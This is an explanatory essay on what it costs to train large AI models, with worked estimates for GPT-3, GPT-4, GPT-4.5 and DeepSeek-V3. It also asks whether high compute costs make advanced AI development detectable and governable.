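# What large AI models cost to train, and whether advanced AI needs sustained, centralised investment

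## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and other output after training on very large collections of data. Few organisations can buy the amount of computing power, or compute, that this training takes. The compute for GPT-3, the largest known model of its kind in 2020, cost a few million dollars. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), although that sum also covers research and service to customers. People often infer from such figures that advanced AI can come only from a deliberate, expensive project run by a few rich organisations, and that governments will therefore be able to see it coming and regulate it. Some steps in this inference have much better support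 than others.

The cost of a single model became a public question with GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI built and made public in the middle of 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a design close to that of GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times larger. The larger model could often perform a new task after seeing a handful of examples in its input, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, describes as mostly absent in GPT-2. The increase in size that brought this ability also made the model more expensive to train. When a bug let some test material into the training data, the team did not retrain the model because a second run would have cost too much.

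In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss the implications of GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarise the meeting, without naming the speakers, in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. One participant compared work at this scale to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills. Another suggestion was to give universities more computing power so that academics could study such models at all. Participants also thought that a developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results. These remarks are in tension, because a price that universities can't afford looks like a lasting barrier, but such a short lead suggests that other developers can soon catch up.

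### Basic terms

A language model is a large mathematical function, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the computer calculates the probability the model gives each possible next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The usual score is the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. An average American child hears around 6 million words a year, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). At that rate, hearing GPT-3's training text would take tens of thousands of years.

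A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is a different quantity.) Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a large model does not always need more of it than a small one. Brown and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters and an older model, RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million each took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The larger model needed no more compute because OpenAI trained it on far fewer tokens for its size.

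Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run, far fewer than its training required, though a popular service runs many copies at once. Whether training or inference takes more computing depends on the company. Google estimated that inference used 60% of the energy of its machine-learning work from 2019 to 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute served customers in the first half of 2026.

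Both activities run on AI chips, which are processors that carry out many operations in parallel. Most descend from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images. GPT-3 was too large to fit in one chip's memory, so OpenAI split it across many chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, and distance slows the exchange, so developers usually put them together in a data centre, an industrial building with its own power supply, cooling and fast internal network. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

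A frontier model is one of the most capable or most compute-intensive models at the time of its release. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but no longer is. The frontier cost is the cost of building the most capable model at a given date. The fixed-capability cost is the cost, at a given date, of matching a level of capability that an earlier model has already reached. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training at the frontier rises 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, which makes the same amount of computation about a third cheaper each year. Better methods and data lower the fixed-capability cost further because a developer needs less compute for the same performance, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. The claims that AI is getting more expensive and that it is getting cheaper may therefore both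 be right, if the first refers to the frontier cost and the second to the fixed-capability cost.

### The argument

Laid out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. More capable AI needs more compute.
2. That much compute costs more than small actors can pay.
3. The price does not fall fast enough to let others follow in time.
4. The developer must gather the compute under central control.
5. The spending must continue for years.

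Its proponents draw two conclusions:

- (A) Advanced AI will be the deliberate project of a few rich actors. Nobody will produce it by accident or invent it in a garage.
- (B) Governments can therefore see it and govern it.

The need for compute and its price show only that there is a barrier at a given moment. If that were the whole argument, an inventor without money could wait for cheaper chips and better methods. The premise about falling prices rules this out, but its weak point is the phrase "in time", which means different things for the two conclusions. For conclusion A it means before the leaders reach advanced AI, and for conclusion B it means before governments have rules and inspectors in place. A nine-month lead might decide a race between two companies but still give a legislature far too little time to act.

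The argument needs central control as well as sustained spending. Without central control, thousands of volunteers might pool their machines, or many firms might each contribute a part, and there would be no single project to find. Sustained spending rules out a lucky one-off purchase. It also explains the word "deliberate", since a board or ministry that funds a project for years has to keep deciding to continue.

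Even if all five premises hold, conclusion A rules out only an accidental project, and a deliberate project can still produce capabilities that nobody intended. Sastry and colleagues describe scaling laws, the regular curves along which a model's loss falls as developers add compute, data and parameters. The curves predict loss well, but they less reliably predict performance on a particular task, which can improve suddenly. A company may therefore know exactly what it is spending on a model without knowing what the model will be able to do.

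Conclusion B doesn't follow from A alone, because a large project might be secret or belong to a government that answers to no outside regulator. Sastry and colleagues supply the missing step by pointing to four properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Access is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. The amount is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating key steps in making the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them easily.

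### Three claims under one argument

Discussions of AI training costs often conflate three claims: that the most advanced models are expensive to train today, that they must be expensive, and that their cost makes them governable. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a person can accept one without the others.

Accounts and estimates show that developing frontier AI is expensive today, even if the exact figures can be disputed. They do not show why companies spend so much. Some of the money pays for the final training run, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether poorer developers can compete, reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. A follower who already knew which experiments had worked might be able to skip some of them. Companies may also spend more to move faster because a rival is close behind. Current spending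 therefore does not show that the same result requires as much money.

The claim that frontier AI must be expensive covers every possible method, including those nobody has found, so the success of today's costly methods is only indirect evidence for it. An online essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, takes nearly the opposite view. It gives an 85% probability that one high-end gaming computer on sale in 2033 will be enough for human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn and understand whatever a human can) at a fifth of human speed or better. This is one person's judgement, and a computer that can run such a system might still be far too weak to train it. But if the judgement is right, the world may be heading for an overhang, in which sufficient hardware is already in circulation before anyone discovers how to use it. Present spending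 would then reflect ignorance of a cheaper method, and discovering that method could quickly remove the cost barrier.

The claim that expense makes AI governable is about institutions as much as technology. A regulator needs something physical to find and count, and the legal power to act on it. Price is a poor guide to how easily something can be controlled, since a cheap component with one manufacturer may be easier to control than an expensive one with fifty. Training a model also costs far more than possessing a copy. Once a developer has trained a model, a thief can copy its parameters, and the owner can publish them as an open-weight model, which anybody with suitable hardware can download and run. Sastry and colleagues use this fact to argue that governments should regulate development and not only deployment, since nobody could reliably find every copy afterwards. Their case for acting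 early is reasonable, but it also implies that the control expense provides may end once the parameters are stolen or published.

### Which premises are in dispute

Few people dispute that frontier compute currently costs more than small actors can pay, but "small" can describe very different actors. Hobbyists cannot afford it. The developers that Epoch AI calls "compute-poor", however, are companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and a cost that stops a hobbyist does not necessarily stop them.

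The link between capability and compute has wide support, though some sources question how far it extends. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It doubts that greater efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but does not rule this out. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that the most influential models are not always the largest. It gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and used less compute than the largest models of its time. Sastry and colleagues accept this point for specialised systems, and list narrow models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their own proposal. The link is therefore better supported for general-purpose systems than for AI as a whole.

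The sharpest dispute concerns falling prices. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes research on "meek" models, which are built on a small fixed budget while the leaders' investment multiplies by 3.6 each year. The researchers expect the gap in performance to close and, MIT Sloan reports, think regulators have only a brief "governance window" while big organisations still hold an advantage. On this view, the high cost of frontier AI gives governments some time but very little lasting control. The objection therefore challenges conclusion B even if the leaders keep outspending everyone else.

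Whether the spending must continue for years is harder to judge, because a company's plans show what it believes it needs, which may be more than the technology requires. Anthropic's plans are large, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the company's success as dependent on access to computing power. A sudden gain in efficiency could make some of the planned spending unnecessary, though a company might instead spend the savings on an even larger model.

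Central control faces a technical objection and an economic one. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that projects would be harder to detect if it became practical to spread training over many data centres or weaker chips. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* makes the economic objection. It argues that a leading company that spends its revenue on more compute has to keep raising money from outside, which gives investors a view of its activities and decisions. This objection also lends some support to conclusion B, because a developer that depends on other people's money finds it harder to work unseen.

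## What GPT-3 cost to train

OpenAI did not publish the cost of training GPT-3, so every figure is an outsider's estimate. Estimators usually calculate how many operations the training required, then price the chip time needed to perform them. The operation count is reliable to within roughly 10%. The price depends on how fast the chips ran and who owned them, so estimates for the same run on the same type of chip can be as far apart as $2 million and $5 million.

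### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the training compute of most language models:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for a single token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It calculates how the loss depends on each parameter. To correct the earlier layers, it also calculates how the loss depends on each intermediate result inside the model. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds another 4 FLOP.

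For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, but they used the same rule with a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion, so the close match is not an independent check. They also give the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others around it. Attention typically takes less than 10% of the compute in models of this kind, according to Brown and colleagues. The rule should also count only the parameters that a model uses for each token. GPT-3 uses all of them, but some designs don't. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. According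 to figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), training it took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

The number of tokens is another source of error. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, but some accounts give the figure as 499 billion, which is the size of the full dataset OpenAI assembled. The training run drew on the sources unevenly, passing over Wikipedia more than three times but using less than half of the filtered web pages, which made up most of the dataset. Putting 499 billion into the rule gives a total that is two-thirds too high.

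### From operations to dollars

*OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written by Li for the GPU rental company Lambda Labs, gives an early estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train. Li assumed that a single V100, the Nvidia chip OpenAI had used, did all the training at 28 teraFLOP/s, or 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the 3.14 × 10²³ operations required would take 355 years. At $1.50 an hour, a low rate for customers who reserve chips for three years, the total was about $4.6 million.

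Li presented the figure as hypothetical. Li was still waiting for OpenAI to describe its equipment, and the calculation used Lambda's own price, whereas OpenAI had used Microsoft's cluster. The figure is what an outside customer would have paid for the same number of chip-hours at a favourable public price, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI paid.

The assumed speed was also a guess, though a good one. The V100 has circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, called Tensor Cores, and Li put their theoretical speed at 112 teraFLOP/s. Li doubted that real training would come near this and assumed 28 teraFLOP/s, double the chip's ordinary speed. OpenAI later gave Patterson and colleagues its own measurement of 24.6 teraFLOP/s, a utilisation of about 20% given the 125 teraFLOP/s they list as the chip's peak. At the measured speed, the run needed 3.55 million chip-hours, which would have cost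 $5.3 million at Li's price.

A rental price includes the cloud company's profit, so Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats cloud prices, especially those without a discount, as an upper bound on the true cost. A developer that owns its chips still has them when the run ends, but they have lost part of their value. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate this amortised cost in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear, charge each training run for the share of that loss that corresponds to the chip-hours it used, and add the cost of energy.

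On this basis, Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $2 million in 2023 dollars. That is roughly 56 cents for each of the 3.55 million chip-hours, compared with Li's $1.50. The gap is roughly consistent with Cottier and colleagues' finding that costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. Both figures are estimates rather than recorded payments. The amortised figure is probably closer to what the run cost the cluster's owner, and the rental figure to what an outsider would have had to pay.

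### The same run on newer chips

The number of operations in GPT-3's training run is fixed, so anyone can recalculate the run's cost for later hardware. If an Nvidia H100, a newer chip, has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, runs at 40% utilisation and rents for $2 an hour, it performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second. The run would then take about 220,000 chip-hours and cost $0.44 million, less than a tenth of Li's estimate.

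The assumed utilisation is realistic for a well-run cluster. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper on software for training with more than 10,000 GPUs, reports 55.2% utilisation on a model of GPT-3's size, compared with about 41% for older software on the same task. The 12,288 GPUs processed nearly 2 million tokens a second, a rate at which GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days. However, those GPUs were slower than H100s, and a small team on rented machines might achieve lower utilisation.

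The table below prices the same 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP under different assumptions.

| Assumed hardware and speed | Speed achieved per chip | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, speed assumed by Li | 28 teraFLOP/s | 3.12 million | $1.50 | $4.7 million |
| V100, speed measured by OpenAI | 24.6 teraFLOP/s | 3.55 million | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
| V100 at its full peak | 125 teraFLOP/s | 0.70 million | $1.50 | $1.0 million |
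| H100 at 20% utilisation | 198 teraFLOP/s | 0.44 million | $2.00 | $0.88 million |
| H100 at 40% utilisation | 396 teraFLOP/s | 0.22 million | $2.00 | $0.44 million |

(Li rounded the result in the top row down to $4.6 million.)

The estimated cost depends most on the speed each chip achieves. The H100 estimate assumes a price per chip-hour a third higher than Li's, but one-fourteenth as many chip-hours. Most of that reduction comes from the H100's peak speed, which is about eight times the V100's, and the rest comes from running the chip closer to its peak.

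Utilisation greatly affects the cost even when the chip stays the same. Assuming that training reached the V100's data-sheet peak speed would put GPT-3's cost at $1 million, a fifth of what the measured speed implies. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI assumed 35% utilisation for every model, which is a reasonable average but would understate GPT-3's chip-hours by more than 40%. Epoch AI warned that true costs might be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

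The repricing accounts only for cheaper hardware, not for gains in algorithmic efficiency, because it assumes that a developer repeats OpenAI's run exactly, with the same design and number of tokens.

### Why chips fall short of their peak, and the 34-day error

Much of the lost speed comes from chips waiting for work. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers can place its layers on several chips in a row, like stations on an assembly line. The later chips stand idle until work reaches them. The backward pass then runs in the opposite direction, so the later chips finish first and stand idle again while the earlier ones complete the batch. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives the ratio of idle time to useful working time as (p − 1)/m, where p is the number of stations and m is the number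 of small portions in the batch. With 8 stations and 32 portions, the ratio is about 22%. Using more portions reduces the waiting, but it requires either smaller portions, which chips handle less efficiently, or a larger batch.

Software can change the cost of training a model on the same chips. Narayanan and colleagues measured how quickly 1,536 A100s, the Nvidia generation between the V100 and the H100, could train a model of GPT-3's design. With their method of dividing the work, each chip reached 141 teraFLOP/s, and training on 300 billion tokens would have taken 23 days. A rival method that did not split the model in the same way reached 44 teraFLOP/s per chip and would have taken 74 days. The rival method did much better on fewer chips, so the threefold gap reflects how well each method suits a large cluster.

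In the same paper, Narayanan and colleagues projected that training GPT-3 on their system would take 34 days with 1,024 A100s. Many accounts wrongly report this as how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI had trained it the year before, on V100s, and Narayanan and colleagues mention that the real run used roughly 10,000 GPUs.

Their calculation is easy to reproduce. They measured 140 teraFLOP/s per chip and estimated the training time as

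8 × tokens × parameters ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip)

which gives 34 days for 1,024 chips. The formula has an 8 where the usual rule has a 6 because their software saves memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. That repeats the forward pass and adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token. The repeated work keeps the chips busy but does not train the model any further. Their reported 45% of peak speed includes it, and without it the figure is about 34%. Two utilisation figures are therefore comparable only if both count the same operations.

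The projection comes to about 836,000 chip-hours, less than a quarter of what the V100s needed. A cost estimate based on the mistaken account would therefore be for a newer chip and better software than OpenAI had. Nor can the cost be estimated from the number of days alone. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that going from 384 chips to 1,536 would cut the training time from 84 days to 23 but raise the total chip time by only about 10%.

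### Energy and carbon

Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Each V100 chip, with its share of memory, fans and other server parts, drew 330 watts on average. The data centre needed a further 10% for cooling and distributing the power. Multiplying 3.55 million chip-hours by 330 watts and by 1.10 gives the total.

Patterson and colleagues describe the run as 10,000 chips working for 14.8 days, which would mean a steady draw of about 3.6 megawatts. The energy total does not depend on the number of chips, because twice as many at the same speed would have finished in half the time and used the same amount of electricity. It depends on the number of operations, the speed and power of each chip, and the data centre's overhead. OpenAI supplied measurements of all four, so the energy estimate is considerably firmer than any of the prices.

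*Carbontracker* (2020), an earlier paper on software for tracking the energy use of training, estimated GPT-3's energy use without such measurements. It assumed that the chips ran at a theoretical peak of 130 teraFLOP/s and drew 250 watts, which gives about 189 megawatt-hours, less than a sixth of the later figure. A small part of the difference comes from the lower power, and most of it from the assumed speed, which was more than five times what OpenAI measured.

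The carbon estimate is less certain than the energy estimate because it depends on where the electricity came from. Patterson and colleagues used the United States average of 0.429 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour and arrived at 552 tonnes. They estimate that a passenger jet emits about that much in three round trips between San Francisco and New York. The same training run would have emitted about 700 tonnes at the rate they give for a Google data centre in Taiwan (0.545 kilograms), and about 100 tonnes at the rate for a Google site in Iowa (0.080 kilograms, after deducting the clean power Google buys there). These totals exclude emissions from manufacturing the chips.

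Electricity was a small part of the expense. At an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 1,287 megawatt-hours used in training would have cost about $129,000, or roughly 6% of Epoch AI's $2 million estimate. Brown and colleagues estimated that the trained model could produce 100 pages of text for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, GPT-3 would have had to write around 320 million pages to use as much electricity as its training did.

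### What the estimates leave out

These figures cover one successful run, but OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which added about 14% to the compute by Brown and colleagues' own counts. No comparable public count exists for the experiments and failed attempts. Patterson and colleagues note that developers rarely publish how much computing a whole project used, and that outsiders could not check such a figure if they did. They cite one project in which the search for a good design took about as much computing as the final training.

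Cottier and colleagues assume that the whole development of a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run, a range they base partly on evidence about GPT-3. This raises the amortised hardware cost of GPT-3 to about $4 million. They also estimate that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of development costs across four large models, one of which was GPT-3.

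Both the rental price and the amortised price also apply only once somebody has built the cluster. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware for a frontier model costs ten to a hundred times the amortised cost of the final run. For GPT-3, that would mean between $20 million and $200 million before training could begin. Microsoft provided the machines, so OpenAI did not have to buy them.

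## What counts as the cost of a model

Reasonable published figures for the cost of a single model can differ twentyfold because they count different things. In one paper, Cottier and colleagues give three figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023: $40 million for the final training run, $90 million for the use of hardware over the model's whole development, and $800 million to buy the machines. People get confused when they compare one kind of figure for one model with another kind for its rival.

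It helps to separate four costs:

- The cost of the *final training run* is the price of the chip time and energy that went into the released model.
- The cost of *R&D compute* also includes experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and synthetic data (training material that other models generate).
- *Total development* adds the pay of researchers and engineers.
- The *capital cost of the cluster* is the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, which somebody has to pay before training can start.

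The cost of the final run is roughly what a developer would pay to repeat it if it already knew exactly what to do. A newcomer without that knowledge also has to pay for experiments and staff. The capital cost falls on whoever buys the hardware, which may not be the developer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing equipment in 2024 and relied on cloud companies.

R&D compute can refer to one model or to a whole company. Cottier and colleagues estimate the compute used to develop a particular model, while company accounts cover everything a developer worked on in a given period, including unsuccessful projects. The table below uses the narrower meaning.

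| Cost | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, amortised | $2 million | $40 million |
| Hardware for the model's whole development, amortised | $4 million | $90 million |
| Total development, including staff | about $6–9 million | about $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $20–200 million | $800 million |

The total development row is a rough calculation. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost across four large models, so dividing the hardware cost by those shares gives the range.

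A cluster costs so much more than a run because the run occupies it for only part of its useful life. On Cottier and colleagues' assumptions, three months of training uses up about 8% of the hardware's value, and the owner can use the rest for other models. The owner must still pay the full price up front, and that price has risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year in Cottier and colleagues' data. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, a size that several companies are now building, at $38 billion.

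### How to price a final run

Cottier and colleagues' preferred method starts with the price of a chip. They multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by a further 1.23 for the network between servers. A $10,000 chip therefore adds about $20,200 to the estimated cost of the cluster.

The formula first reduces the chip's value by about 28% a year from its release until training starts. During training, it deducts about 32% of the chip's value at the start of training per year, because it assumes the value keeps falling in a straight line at its initial, steepest rate. For the $10,000 chip, this comes to about 74 cents an hour if the chip is new when training starts and 54 cents if it came out a year earlier.

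For the simpler rental method, Cottier and colleagues priced each chip at its historical rental rate on the cloud service the developer probably used. They consider this less reliable for an individual model, since large developers tend to own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company. The method is still useful for checking growth over time, because overstating every model's cost by the same factor would not change the growth rate.

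Both methods have gaps. The amortised cost leaves out interest on borrowed money, the data-centre building and the price of training data. It also leaves out the hours when the chips sit idle between runs, although their owner loses money on those hours too. Google's models are especially hard to cost because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues priced a TPU by averaging an estimate of its manufacturing cost with an estimate of what a comparable Nvidia chip would have cost.

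On average, the AI chips account for 44% of the amortised cost of a final run. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. Energy's share falls to between 2% and 6% when the total also includes staff and the computing for earlier experiments.

Staff costs are the hardest part to estimate from outside the company. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of a full-time job on it, at a median full-time rate of $330,000 a year. The results depend heavily on how they value company shares. Leaving shares out reduces staff costs from 29–49% of development costs to a third or less. The number of named contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, but hardware costs rose even faster, and staff costs hardly changed as a proportion of the total.

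Figures that Epoch AI took from the share prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, allow a partial check on Cottier and colleagues' range. MiniMax's staff cost about a third as much as its R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's cost about two-fifths as much in the first half. On these figures, staff made up 25% to 28% of the combined cost of staff and R&D compute, a little below the range. The accounts cover all employees, including those in sales and administration, so the share for researchers alone must be smaller.

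### Why one growth rate is 2.4 and another 3.5

Cottier and colleagues applied the amortised method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They found that the cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used rental prices instead, they found almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

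From this trend, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The calculation multiplies GPT-4's $40 million cost in March 2023 by 2.4 for each of the following 3.8 years, which gives $1.1 billion. That figure includes only the final training run. They note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a run costing close to $1 billion as early as 2024.

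The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster growth rate for spending, 3.5-fold a year. This fits the same page's estimate that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If spending grows 3.5-fold each year while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, total computing grows by 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2-fold. The agreement is good, but it is only a check on consistency. The rates cover different periods, and the calculation assumes that chips run at a constant share of their peak speed.

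The estimates of 2.4 and 3.5 cover different models and years, which probably explains much of the gap between them. Cottier and colleagues' data begin earlier, stop at the end of 2023 and include systems other than language models, such as AlphaZero, which plays board games. Epoch AI's figure for compute growth covers only the top five language models since 2020. The uncertain prices of Google's TPU chips also matter. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on those chips, their estimate rose to about 3.0, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7 that includes Epoch AI's newer rate.

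If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from the same $40 million, a training run would cost about $4.7 billion at the start of 2027, more than four times Cottier and colleagues' forecast.

### The case of GPT-4.5

The cost of GPT-4.5 shows how wide the uncertainty is for a single recent model. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 but has not published its cost. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost directly from the number of chips and the training time. It gave each quantity a low and a high value, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the low one and a 10% chance that it was above the high one.

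| Quantity | Low | High | Central value used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 65,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days | 120 days |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.00 |

The central values give

65,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $370 million

The three low values together give $130 million and the three high values $1.2 billion, but all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the three errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the cost lies between $200 million and $750 million.

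GPT-4.5 allows a rough test of the two growth rates. Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the amortised cost of the most expensive run would have risen from $40 million to about $215 million at 2.4-fold a year, or to about $440 million at 3.5-fold. The $370 million for GPT-4.5 is a rental cost. Rental costs were on average about twice amortised costs, so the model's amortised cost was perhaps $185 million, which is closer to the slower trend. One model cannot show which rate is right, particularly as another company may have paid for a more expensive run in the same period.

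### How small a part the final run is

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so a final training run costing $370 million would be about 7% of that. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, whose spending became public when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
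|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies' prospectuses give total R&D compute spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate how much went to final runs. They divided the number of operations behind each released model by the speed they expected the chips to achieve, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. For ordinary training, they assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35%. Because developers pay for computing some months before a model appears, they matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities to find the likely range.

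MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a model that generates video. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing services it bought from others but not its own machines, so its true total is larger and its share for final runs is smaller.

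The assumed speed of reinforcement learning is also unsettled. In this later stage of training, a model produces answers and learns from their scores. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Lower utilisation means more chip-hours for the same number of operations, and therefore a more expensive final run.

The OpenAI figures come from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to press reports of these documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, but the accounts had spread the research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which would make research spending in 2024 $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the costs were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the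 share for final runs would be 8%. Without any adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. An error in the estimated cost of GPT-4.5 would change the share more, since that model makes up most of the final-run spending. If GPT-4.5 cost $750 million, the share would be about 17%.

None of these corrections would make final runs the larger part of the spending. The exact percentages are less certain, and three companies are too few to show how the share varies across the industry. Denain and Wu also measure dollars rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the money.

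Denain and Wu count everything a company spends, including basic research and models that it never releases, so these shares are not directly comparable with Cottier and colleagues' estimates for a single model. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the final run at least 25% of the total. They based this range largely on models from 2020 to 2022, and experiments may take a larger share now. Multiplying the cost of a recent final run by four will therefore probably underestimate a company's research spending.

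### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known low cost for a large model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024. The figure is credible, but it covers only the final training run. Many people still compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, and concluded that DeepSeek had matched them for less than a hundredth of the cost.

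The paper reports 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The main stage of training took 2.664 million of these. Another 119,000 went into teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 into post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $5.576 million.

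Readers can check the reported number of hours using the rule for training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion and by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly ten times as many as for GPT-3. Finishing in 2.664 million chip-hours would require each chip to average about 343 teraFLOP/s, or 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the format most developers use. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes even faster. The required speed is therefore plausible, though reaching it takes good engineering.

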